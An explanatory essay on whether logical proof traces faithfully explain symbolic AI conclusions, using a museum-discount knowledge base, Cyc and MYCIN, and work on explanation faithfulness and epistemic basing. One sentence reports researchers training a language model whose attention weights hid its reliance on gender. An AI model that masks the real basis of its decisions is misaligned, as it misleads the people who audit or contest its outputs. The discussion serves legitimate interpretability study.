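# Whether Logical Proof Traces Are Faithful Explanations of an AI System's Conclusions

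## How a symbolic system reaches a conclusion and records why

A symbolic AI system works from statements that people have written in a formal language. It applies fixed rules of inference to those statements, and when it reaches a conclusion, it can print a proof trace, which lists the premises and steps that support the conclusion. Designers of medical advisers, theorem provers and commercial reasoning systems have long offered the trace as the explanation of the answer. It is appealing because a reader can check it line by line. But a trace that is correct in every line may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately represent what made the system reach its conclusion.

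The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) identifies two main parts of a symbolic system. The knowledge base is a set of facts and rules, and the inference engine is the program that derives conclusions from them. The same engine can reason about a different subject with a different knowledge base.

### Facts, rules and entailment

David Poole and Alan Mackworth set out the simplest useful version of this machinery in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), under *Propositional Definite Clauses*. A rule has a head and a body, and takes the form

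h ← a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₘ

which reads "h if a₁ and … and aₘ". A fact is the special case with no body: it holds unconditionally.

Take a museum that decides who gets in free. Its knowledge base has three facts about a visitor, Ana, and three rules.

| Label | In English | In the formal language |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Ana is a resident | resident(ana) |
| F2 | Ana is a student | student(ana) |
| F3 | Ana is under 25 | under_25(ana) |
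| R1 | Students get a discount | discount(X) ← student(X) |
| R2 | Residents under 25 get a discount | discount(X) ← resident(X) ∧ under_25(X) |
| R3 | Anyone with a discount gets free entry unless suspended | free_entry(X) ← discount(X) ∧ ∼suspended(X) |

The letter X stands for any person, and the engine replaces it with a name when it applies a rule. The sign ∼ means "not" in a special sense that the run below illustrates.

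Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are. F2 and R1 entail that Ana gets a discount, because there is no possible situation in which Ana is a student, every student gets a discount and Ana doesn't get one. Entailment is a relation between statements, and it holds whether or not a computer ever works it out. A proof is a step-by-step demonstration that the conclusion follows, which a computer can produce mechanically. Logicians write KB ⊨ g to mean that the knowledge base entails g, and KB ⊢ g to mean that some procedure can derive g from it. The procedure is sound if it derives only what the knowledge base entails, and complete if it can derive everything the knowledge base entails.

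Soundness and completeness are guarantees about which conclusions a procedure can reach. They do not determine which of several proofs it will find or what it will try along the way.

### Forward and backward chaining

An engine can work forward from the facts. In the version Poole and Mackworth describe, the engine keeps a growing set of established statements. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all in the set but whose head is not, adds the head, and repeats until no such rule remains. With Ana's knowledge base, it collects the three facts and then might apply R1 and add the discount. R2's conditions are also satisfied, but the engine never applies R2 because the discount is already in the set. If it had picked R2 first, it would never have applied R1.

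Backward chaining works from the question towards the facts. The engine keeps a list of goals. It selects one, finds a rule with that goal as its head, and replaces the goal with the conditions in the rule's body. The engine removes any goal that matches a fact, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. Unlike forward chaining, which derives everything it can, backward chaining proves only statements that bear on the query. However, the engine may choose the wrong rule and have to go back and try another.

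Suppose a clerk asks whether Ana gets free entry. The engine takes goals from left to right and tries rules in the order they appear in the table above.

| Step | Goals still to prove | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | free_entry(ana) | Finds one rule with this head, R3, and puts its two conditions in place of the goal |
| 2 | discount(ana), ∼suspended(ana) | Finds two rules for the discount; tries R1 and holds R2 in reserve |
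| 3 | student(ana), ∼suspended(ana) | Matches student(ana) to F2 |
| 4 | ∼suspended(ana) | Starts a separate attempt to prove suspended(ana), finds no fact or rule with that head, and so counts the condition as met |
| 5 | none | Answers yes |

It can then print a trace, with each conclusion above the things that support it:

```
free_entry(ana)             by R3
    discount(ana)           by R1
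        student(ana)        fact F2
    not suspended(ana)      no proof of suspended(ana) found
```

The last line differs from the others because nothing in the knowledge base states that Ana is in good standing. The engine treated "Ana is suspended" as false because it failed to prove it, a method known as negation as failure. The same textbook explains, under *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, that this method assumes the rules and facts for a statement cover every case in which the statement is true. If the museum records all its suspensions, the absence of a record is good evidence that Ana is not suspended, but the engine will give the same answer and print the same trace even if half the suspensions are missing from the records.

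The six statements do not strictly entail that Ana gets free entry, because they are compatible with her being suspended. The conclusion follows only with the added assumption of completeness. This makes R3 a default rule, one that holds unless there is evidence of an exception. Adding the fact suspended(ana) would remove the conclusion, even with the original six statements unchanged. By contrast, no new fact about Ana could remove the conclusion that she gets the discount.

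### One discount, two proofs

Ana's discount can be proved in two ways that share no premises. One proof uses F2 and R1, the student fact and the student rule. The other uses F1, F3 and R2, which concern residence and age. The trace contains only the student proof because R1 comes before R2 and the engine stopped searching once R1 succeeded.

If the museum swaps the two rules in the file, the meaning of the knowledge base doesn't change, but the engine reaches R2 first and the trace gives Ana's residence and age as the grounds for the discount. The path the engine finds determines which proof it prints but, as Poole and Mackworth remark of backward chaining in general, does not affect whether a query follows from the knowledge base.

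A trace also leaves out failed attempts. If the rules are back in their original order but F2, the record that Ana is a student, is deleted, the engine still tries R1, the student rule, first. It searches for student(ana), finds nothing, returns to the discount goal and tries R2, which succeeds. The new trace lists only R2, F1 and F3, with no sign of the failed attempt at R1.

The search for a proof includes every rule the engine tried, every dead end and the order of the attempts. The proof itself keeps only the steps that support the conclusion. Leaving out the rest is sensible for checking the answer, because a failed attempt to use R1 has no bearing on whether R2 gives Ana a discount.

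Search control is whatever decides which rules, goals and branches an engine tries, in what order and for how long. It can affect whether the engine finds a proof at all, as well as which proof it finds. Poole and Mackworth give a five-line knowledge base in which g holds if a does, a if b, b if a, and g also holds if c does, with c given as a fact. Forward chaining derives c and g and halts. An engine that chains backward and starts with the rule "g if a" cycles between a and b indefinitely and never reaches the easy proof through c, unless it checks for cycles. The knowledge base entails g throughout, and a trace of the easy proof would look the same whether the engine had found it at once or only after someone reordered the rules.

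### What a trace is supposed to explain

Engines usually let the user explore a trace one piece at a time. In AILog, the logic engine that accompanies Poole and Mackworth's book, the user types "how" after an answer, and the engine displays the rule that succeeded with that answer as its head (*How?*, AILog manual, artint.info). The user can then ask how the engine proved any numbered condition of that rule, and so follow the proof down to the facts. For Ana, "how" would display R3, and asking about R3's first condition would display R1. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, let users ask similar questions.

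The second edition of the textbook, under *Knowledge Representation Issues*, gives this facility two purposes, to justify the system's answer and to explain how the system found it. Doctors need grounds to believe a program's diagnosis because they are legally responsible for treatment they base on it. Poole and Mackworth use the same mechanism for both purposes, and count it as an advantage that the user need not know anything about "the proof procedure or the actual computation". This is clearly an advantage for justification, since a doctor can judge a chain of medical rules without knowing any computer science. But it is odd to leave the actual computation out of an explanation of how the system found its answer, because the system found it through that computation.

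*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) makes the strongest recent case for traces. Doug Lenat founded the Cyc project, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who criticizes relying on neural networks alone. Cyc, begun in 1984, consists of a knowledge base of common sense, largely written by hand, and the inference engines that reason from it. According to the *Technology Overview* (2021) published by its developer, Cycorp, Cyc contains about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions.

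Lenat and Marcus list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and they put explanation first. The system should be able to "recount its line of reasoning behind any answer it gives". A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should get more and more fundamental knowledge, down to first principles and statements the system takes as given. Every fact and rule of thumb in the chain should come with a record of its source. They acknowledge that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but think it is right for science and for decisions about things like health care and money. They also want the explanation to be concise and to leave out what the user already knows, so the user will often see only part of the full record.

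Lenat and Marcus say Cyc meets the requirement by producing a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" for every argument it makes, including the provenance of each fact and rule used. According to Cycorp, the chains end in a note of which source supplied the information, in what context, and when. In the museum's case, such a record might add that F2 came from a university register in September and R1 from the current price list, which would let a clerk spot an out-of-date entry. Lenat and Marcus contrast Cyc with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which in their view cannot soundly explain how they reached their conclusions.

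Lenat and Marcus give the example of a parent who sees a daughter take her first step, and ask whether the parent is smiling. The engine has six common-sense premises, including that people love their children and that people smile when something makes them happy. It assumes that the parent is not smiling, combines premises two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after a handful of steps, so it rejects the assumption. Lenat and Marcus write, "The entire step-by-step deduction chain is the answer to *Why?*" They then begin to put the chain into English: your daughters are your children, you love your children, so you love your daughters. This gives a good reason to expect a smile, but it leaves out the engine's initial assumption that the parent is not smiling.

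Lenat and Marcus call such chains arguments and reserve "proof" for something stricter, because a premise such as "parents love their children" is usually but not always true. Cyc often finds arguments on both sides of a question and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, that most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc prefers the argument for Basque because it is more specific. An explanation of why Cyc answered "Basque" needs to include that preference as well as the winning argument, but the complete trace Lenat and Marcus promise, as they word it, covers each argument separately.

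Cycorp (2021) defines a justification in Cyc as a list of supports that "show why an answer was returned". Its glossary also describes settings that make the engine favour some methods of proof, avoid others and stop at certain limits. These settings also help determine which answer is returned, but a list of supports need not include them.

These descriptions all come from people who built or championed the system. Lenat and Marcus report no experiment that compares Cyc's traces with the computation behind them. Čyras and colleagues, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, are more guarded. They consider it a major problem that the traces of early expert systems (programs that applied a specialist's rules) gave no information about the system's general goals or its strategy for solving a problem. They add that modern reasoning systems can hardly be called explainable "just by virtue of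 being symbolic".

Ana's trace meets much of what Lenat and Marcus ask for. It lists every rule and fact in the proof, it ends in given facts, and the museum could attach a source to each. In the trace, the discount depends on Ana being a student, but it would have followed without that fact. The engine found this proof rather than another because of the order of two lines in a file. The trace shows that free entry follows if the museum's list of suspensions is complete, but that leaves open whether it shows why the system concluded that Ana gets in free.

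## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Most recent work on faithfulness comes from neural network researchers, because nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly off a network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will get better at producing text that people accept, but nothing in its training ties the text to the way the model reached its answer.

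Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. Even an explanation that improves people's decisions can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions by letting them spot wrong answers, but it would not show what the model relied on.

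Faithfulness is also different from soundness. Suppose the museum puts R2, the rule for residents under 25, first in its file, and a bug makes the engine apply R2 after checking only residence. A trace that went straight from Ana's residence to her discount would be unsound, because residence alone does not earn a discount, but faithful, because that is what the engine did. A trace that included Ana's age would be sound but unfaithful, because the engine never checked her age. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation method should work for a system's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

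An explanation is complete if it covers every factor relevant to the answer, which is different from the completeness of a proof procedure. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) list completeness alongside minimality, the principle that an explanation should include as few factors as possible. They point out that a copy of all a network's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. The equivalent for a symbolic engine is a log of every operation it performed. A useful trace has to be much shorter than that, so it should be judged by whether its omissions mislead.

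Builders of expert systems had a similar requirement decades earlier. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argued that trust in a system depends on both the quality of its results and a clear description of how it derived them. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed "fidelity" first, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They therefore rejected text that a programmer writes in advance, since the program will change and the text may not. They proposed generating explanations from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. This keeps the explanation up to date with the rules but does not guarantee fidelity to the reasoning, because a program could use the museum's current rules to build a proof that the engine never found.

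Swartout also wanted systems to justify their rules, which goes beyond faithfulness. He observed that a person can follow a recipe and bake a cake without knowing why the baking powder is there. A faithful account of the baking would list the baking powder but would not need to explain its purpose.

### Having a reason and relying on it

Philosophers of knowledge draw a closely related distinction between the reasons a person has for a belief and the reason for which the person holds it. Dwayne Moore describes a student, Trent, who has two reasons to believe that he should ask questions in class: Sonya will notice him, and the professor grades on participation. Trent believes it because of the grading. The link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it is called the basing relation. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses it to separate justified beliefs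 from merely justifiable ones. A person with a merely justifiable belief has good enough reasons for it but does not hold it for those reasons.

The hardest cases involve a good argument that is not why the person holds the belief. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer believes the client did not commit the eighth because tarot cards indicate this. The lawyer then finds a complicated but correct line of reasoning that proves the same thing. But the crimes are so grisly that the lawyer badly wants to believe one murderer committed them all, and only faith in the cards overcomes that wish.

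Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since the lawyer's belief came from the cards alone. Marshall Swain proposed that a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. On this view, the lawyer's belief also rests on the argument. Others hold that a belief rests on a reason if the person regards that reason as a good one.

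Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness is causal, because it concerns the process behind the answer. Lyu and colleagues likewise say that explaining a prediction means finding the factors that led the model to it. By this standard, a proof that was available in the knowledge base but played no part in the computation is not a faithful explanation, even if it supports the answer.

Causation alone is too broad a criterion, however. The encyclopedia quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga, who imagines seeing Sylvia, dropping a cup of tea in surprise and scalding his leg. Seeing Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for that belief. An engine's answers also have causes that are not grounds for them, such as the power supply and the order of the rules in the museum's file. The power supply does not belong in an explanation of Ana's free entry,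 but the order of the rules is harder to dismiss because it determined which grounds the engine used.

### When a deduction fails to explain

A proof trace is a deduction, and philosophers of science once widely held that explaining something means deducing it. In Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, one explains a fact by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two standard counterexamples to this model.

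A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, tan θ = h/s. One can deduce the shadow's length from the height and the angle, s = h/tan θ, and this seems to explain why the shadow is that long. One can equally well deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, h = s tan θ, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

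In the second example, from Wesley Salmon, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who regularly takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason he won't get pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevant details are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Both examples concern explanations of facts in the world, but a trace may be meant to explain why a program reached its conclusion. In *Simple Explanations and Reasoning* (1988), Rochowiak noted that the explanations expert systems give have the same deductive form as Hempel's. He wrote that they might explain why someone would come to think that a machine part had failed, but not why it failed. Similarly, if a program calculates the flagpole's height from its shadow, the trace is a bad explanation of the height but can be a good explanation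 of the program's conclusion about the height, because the program did infer it from the shadow.

The counterexamples still matter when we are explaining a program's conclusion. The computation causes that conclusion, and a valid deduction can leave out the causes, just as the shadow argument leaves out whatever made the pole tall. If a program used the rule that men who take the pill do not get pregnant, a faithful trace has to include Jones's pills. If it used the simpler rule that men do not get pregnant, a proof that included the pills would be sound but would misrepresent the program. Murray, in *Improving Explanatory Competence*, faced a version of this problem while building a tool that searches for proofs of a knowledge base's own rules. A logical proof can contain any number of trivial steps such as "p implies p", so he needed a separate test of whether a proof was acceptable as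 an explanation.

### The argument for faithful traces

Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery, in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, wrote in 1991 that traces have the attraction of being "a faithful reflection of the reasoning of the system". They were criticizing traces as explanations for ordinary users, and they took this advantage for granted. Spelled out, the case for it has four premises:

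1. The trace records everything the engine used.
2. The recorded steps are those that produced the conclusion.
3. What was left out made no difference.
4. The version shown to the reader has the same content as the record.

Therefore, the displayed trace shows why the system concluded what it did.

The first premise covers the facts, rules and procedures the engine used to derive the conclusion. The third premise covers everything else about the run, such as failed attempts, the order of the search and time limits.

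Premise 1 is false if the record omits something that contributed to the conclusion. The museum might store Ana's date of birth and use a built-in calendar routine to work out that she is under 25. A trace that lists only under_25(ana) omits both the date and the routine, so a clerk could not use it to find an error in either. A programmer can look for such gaps by logging everything the program reads and runs, but the log will also include irrelevant facts, because a program can read a fact without using it. Lyu and colleagues similarly warn that language models encode information they don't use in a given answer.

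To refute premise 2, one would have to show that the engine had the answer before it took the recorded steps, or that it reached the answer in some other way. A reader cannot learn this by checking the printed proof.

One can test premise 3 by changing something the trace omits, keeping everything in the trace the same, and seeing whether the system still reaches the conclusion. Swapping R1 and R2 changes Ana's proof but not her free entry, so premise 3 passes that test. It fails for Poole and Mackworth's five-line knowledge base, where the answer depended on the order of the rules, which a trace of the easy proof of g would omit.

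Premise 4 is false if the display leads a reader to believe something the record does not support. Ana's trace ends with the line "no proof of suspended(ana) found". If the museum's screen shortened this to "Ana is in good standing", a reader would take a failed search for a confirmed fact. Text written in advance can also become false when a rule changes. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a rule about who counts as old contains both a test that compares a man's age with 70 and a written explanation that mentions men over 70. If a programmer raised the age in the test but forgot to change the text, the system would give a false account of its own rule.

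Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone verifies it, so designers should not trust an explanation just because the system produces it in the course of its work. They cite attention weights, which show how strongly a network weighs each word. Researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation of a network is faithful, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Proof traces deserve the same scrutiny, but they are easier to examine because a programmer can read the inference engine's code and compare the trace with a log of the run.

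A trace can still be useful when one premise fails. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular system, task or input. They object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing because every explanation simplifies and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. For example, a trace that omits the calendar routine may be faithful enough for a clerk who only wants to know which discount applied.

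### The same proof from a table

Suppose the museum replaces its engine with something faster. The museum's rules depend on whether a visitor is a resident, whether they are a student, whether they are under 25, and whether they are suspended. These four facts can combine in sixteen ways, so the new system has a table with sixteen rows, each containing an answer. The five rows where the answer is yes also contain the text of a proof, with a space for the visitor's name.

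When Ana arrives, the new system reads the four facts, finds the matching row and prints the same proof as the old engine. The proof is as sound and convincing as before. But the new system read Ana's residence and age, which the proof leaves out, and it did not apply R1 or R3, which the proof includes. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore false of the new system, though they may be true of the old engine.

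Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption without defending it. The museum's two systems conflict with it, because they give the same answer for every possible visitor but reach it in different ways. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption for a similar reason. Sorting algorithms all produce the same ordered list, but they use different methods, and it would be strange if one explanation fitted them all.

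An experiment could tell the museum's two systems apart by changing the rules, but not by varying the visitors. If the museum deletes R1, the student rule, the old engine immediately stops giving older students a discount. The table keeps giving them the discount, and printing a proof that relies on the deleted rule, until someone rebuilds the table.

It also matters how the table was filled in. If the old engine did it, each stored proof accurately records an earlier run, and the answer still depends indirectly on that run. The encyclopedia's entry on basing describes a similar case in people, most of whom believe that tigers are native to Asia but have forgotten how they learned it. Some philosophers say the belief still rests on its original source, while others require a reason that sustains it now. The interpreter that Bench-Capon and colleagues built also reuses proofs. Before trying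 to prove a claim, it checks whether it already has an argument for it, and if so inserts a cross-reference. This seems harmless as long as the rules have not changed in the meantime.

But suppose a clerk filled in the sixteen answers from memory and a programmer added the proofs afterwards. Each proof would then be a post hoc explanation, like the lawyer's argument, because a different process produced it after the answer. Theorem provers that rebuild their proofs once they know the answer fall between these extremes.

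### Deleting Ana's student record

Researchers often test explanations of neural networks by deleting the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. Comprehensiveness measures how much the answer changes without those parts, and sufficiency measures how well the answer is preserved when only those parts are kept. The old engine's trace for Ana's discount marks only the fact that she is a student as important. With both discount rules in place and R1 first, the tests give the following results.

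| Facts about Ana in the knowledge base | Does she get the discount? | Rule in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Student, resident, under 25 | Yes | R1, for students |
| Student only | Yes | R1, for students |
| Resident, under 25 | Yes | R2, for residents under 25 |
| Resident only | No | None |

The trace passes the sufficiency test because the student fact is enough by itself to produce the discount, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the engine still grants the discount when that fact is removed. A tester who relied on deletion would wrongly conclude that the engine had not used the fact, although the trace correctly showed that the engine used it in the original run.

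The same difficulty arises in philosophical work on what it means to base a belief on a reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes the dispositional view, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person would be disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. The engine would keep its conclusion about Ana's discount after losing the student fact, so on this view the conclusion was never based on that fact.

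The encyclopedia compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold the table up alone. Removing either support would leave the table standing, but that doesn't show that the support was bearing no weight. Ana's case is slightly different because the engine never used her residence and age. Swain's theory would still count such unused reasons as part of the basis for a belief, because they would have produced the belief if the actual cause had been missing.

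Kevin McCain's theory of basing suggests a better test, which is to set aside any redundant causes and check whether the belief would change if the reason did. For Ana, the tester would disable R2 and then delete the student fact. The discount would disappear, showing that the fact could support it. However, the tester has to know about every other support, and finding them all requires separate algorithms. The test also can't show which support the engine used. If the tester instead disables R1 and then deletes Ana's residence, the discount also disappears, even though the original run never used her residence.

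The deletion test can also fail to detect an unfaithful trace. If we delete Ana's student record, the system with the sixteen-row table looks up a different row and prints the proof from residence and age, just as the engine does. Its results match the engine's for every combination of facts, so the test gives the table's unfaithful trace the same score as the engine's faithful one.

Lyu and colleagues also point out that deleting a word from a language model's input can leave a sentence ungrammatical, so the model may be reacting to the bad grammar rather than to the missing information. A knowledge base avoids this problem because it remains well formed when someone removes a fact, but the problem of several supports remains.

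### What different uses require

The two museum systems meet different standards. A trace is faithful to the support for a conclusion if its premises are in the knowledge base and its steps lead from them to the conclusion. It is faithful to the process if it accurately represents the computation that produced the answer. The table's proof meets only the first standard. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness requires the second. Čyras and colleagues suggest judging explanations by what their recipients will do with them, and some uses need only the first standard.

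Checking whether Ana is entitled to free entry requires only the support. The clerk can confirm that she is a student, that students get a discount and that she has no suspension on record. This check is the same whether the proof came from a search, a table or a colleague.

Debugging usually requires knowing how the engine reached its conclusion. Bench-Capon and colleagues found traces particularly helpful for detecting incorrect rules while building a knowledge base. If an engine's trace is faithful and its steps are sound, a false conclusion means that at least one of the listed premises is false or that an assumption behind the trace, such as the completeness of the suspension list, has failed. But if a programmer corrected a rule after reading the table's proof, the answer would stay the same. When an engine loops forever, it produces no finished proof, so the programmer needs a record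 of the search.

A person who contests a decision may need either kind of faithfulness, depending on the complaint. Suppose a clerk learns that Ana has left university and, relying on the printed trace, refuses to let her in free. To answer the clerk, Ana needs to know that her residence and age also support free entry. A visitor who suspects that the system took nationality into account needs to know how the system reached its conclusion, because a sound proof from permitted facts would not rule that out. Lyu and colleagues describe how researchers trained a language model so that its attention weights hid its reliance on gender.

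An explanation must cover the most when someone uses it to predict a model's answers. Lyu and colleagues discuss tests of this kind and warn that an explanation may simply give the answer away. A proof trace always does, since its first line is the conclusion. A fair test would therefore use visitors other than the one in the trace. From Ana's trace, a clerk could correctly predict that another student with no suspension will get in free. But the clerk could not predict what will happen to a visitor who is not a student, or to Ana after she graduates. For that, the clerk needs the rules and facts that the proof left out and, for a system that may run out of time, the settings that control its search.

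## Reasons and strategies missing from MYCIN's rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. The program chained backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism causing a case of meningitis, through if-then rules its builders had developed with doctors. It also asked the doctor using it for facts about the patient. Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY to see its purpose, and then HOW to see the grounds for any statement in the reply. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) traces the explanation facilities of later expert systems back to these two commands.

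Two premises in the case for faithful traces are that the trace records everything the engine used and that whatever the trace left out made no difference. MYCIN is a good test of both, and one of its developers spent years studying what its rules omitted.

### How MYCIN answers WHY and HOW

As MYCIN works, it builds a tree with a node for each goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that each node records how the program pursued the goal, by asking the doctor or by trying rules. For each rule MYCIN tried, the tree shows whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which clause failed. The tree therefore keeps the failed attempts that the museum's trace dropped.

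To answer a WHY question, the program finds the rule that needs the missing fact and the higher goal the rule serves. A second WHY moves one level up the tree. HOW moves down the tree to the rules that established a statement, or to the doctor's earlier answer.

MYCIN translates its rules into English by filling in templates for the 60 or so building blocks that make up the rules, so if someone edits a rule, the English changes with it. To explain MYCIN's control structure, Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built in the information it needed about how the interpreter (MYCIN's inference engine) works. None of these routines reads the interpreter's code, so a change to the interpreter could make them out of date, just as a change to a rule can make text written in advance wrong.

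In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. The program's twenty-third question is whether J. Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times.

The first reply is that the answer will help determine whether J. Smith is immunosuppressed. Under Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second reply is that this will help determine whether J. Smith has received corticosteroids, because under Rule 395 a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them. The third reply reaches the goal of identifying the organism. MYCIN has already established that the infection is bacterial meningitis and that only circumstantial evidence is available.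 Under Rule 543, if such a patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence that the organism is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). These numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly to believe each conclusion if the premises are definitely true.

The doctor then answers no. MYCIN concludes through Rules 343 and 395 that J. Smith has not received steroids, and Rule 543 fails. After the consultation, the doctor can ask whether the program considered steroids. MYCIN replies that Rule 543 could have used that information, but its fourth clause was already known to be false. A further question leads the doctor back to Rule 395 and question 23.

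This is a good explanation by most standards. It explains why a rule failed, and it shows a step that a doctor might well dispute, where MYCIN ruled out steroids with complete certainty without asking about them.

The wording can mislead, however. In a dialogue that Scott and colleagues reproduce, one reply lists as "already established" that an organism is facultative, or able to grow with or without oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW, the next reply shows that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for this and 0.2 for the organism being anaerobic. The record contains the uncertainty, but a doctor who stopped at the first reply would have mistaken a probable classification for a settled one.

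### Why MYCIN asks about alcohol before steroids

Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help them. A student watching a consultation may want to know why the program asks about one thing before another. The WHY command gives the purpose of the current question but not the reason for asking it at that point.

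Often the only reason MYCIN considers one possibility before another is the numbering of its rules. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numeric order, the order in which people entered them. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN considers alcoholism first. In an earlier version of *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) called this order "completely arbitrary".

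MYCIN tries every rule that bears on a goal and adds up the evidence, whereas the museum's engine stopped at the first rule that worked. Renumbering MYCIN's rules should therefore change the order of its questions far more than its diagnosis. So the premise that omissions make no difference holds fairly well for a trace meant to explain MYCIN's conclusions, but not for one meant to explain the course of the consultation.

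Even MYCIN's conclusions can depend on the order in which the interpreter tries the rules, which is not part of the rules themselves. Rule 086, for example, applies when an organism's aerobicity (whether it can grow in oxygen) is not known and the culture is more than two days old. It then gives evidence that the organism belongs to one of two types, which Clancey explains as organisms that may take a long time to grow. The rule mentions aerobicity in both its premise and its conclusion, and the interpreter holds back all such rules until it has tried the ordinary ones. If it tried Rule 086 first, aerobicity would always be unknown, and the rule would add its evidence even when another rule was about to settle the question.

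A rule's author chooses the order of its clauses. Rule 543 tests for meningitis before it tests whether the infection is bacterial, and MYCIN cannot explain why. Rule 092, the system's top-level rule, has three clauses that direct the program to gather information about cultures, decide which organisms in them need treatment, and then consider organisms for which there is only circumstantial evidence. Clancey calls this "more a procedure than a logical conjunction".

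Clancey worked out MYCIN's overall plan by listing the program's goals in the order it settles them. It first determines whether there is an infection, then which broad kind, then whether any cultures are contaminated, and only later which specific bacteria to treat. Moving from the general to the particular is sensible, but nobody had written it down as a strategy, so Clancey had to reconstruct it from the way the rules call on each other.

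### Five clauses and one piece of evidence

Clancey found that the clauses of a MYCIN rule serve different purposes, although the rule looks like a list of evidence followed by a conclusion when printed in English. Rule 535 has five clauses and concludes that there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

| Clause of Rule 535 | What it does |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Sets the context and makes MYCIN settle this goal first |
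| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Sets the context |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context and makes MYCIN settle this goal next |
| The patient is over 17 | Screens out a pointless question |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Supplies the evidence |

The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and included the age clause so that the program would not ask whether a child drinks. Other rules contain similar screening clauses. One checks that a complete blood count is available before it uses the white cell count, and another checks whether the patient has had surgery before it checks for neurosurgery. Clancey wrote a program that removed the context and screening clauses from MYCIN's rules for bacterial meningitis, which left only one clause in the vast majority of them.

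A doctor who reads Rule 535 in a trace could easily think that being an adult makes *Diplococcus* more likely. The trace is accurate, since MYCIN did test the patient's age and the test does affect the conclusion. If the patient is a 16-year-old alcoholic, Rule 535 fails and MYCIN loses the evidence from drinking. But age helps cause the program's conclusion without being evidence for it, much as seeing Sylvia helped cause Plantinga's belief that his leg hurt, and the trace doesn't distinguish between the two roles.

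According to Clancey, the certainty factor attached to a causal rule also generally combines two things: how likely the disease is and how important it is to consider the disease when choosing treatment. So the 0.4 for *E. coli* in Rule 543 may partly reflect the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated, although it appears to measure only evidence.

### The reasons behind a rule

When Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975, he understood every word of one of its simplest rules but could not see why it was correct. The rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. It leaves out the reasoning that connects the drug to this advice, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens children's teeth, an undesirable change in the body.

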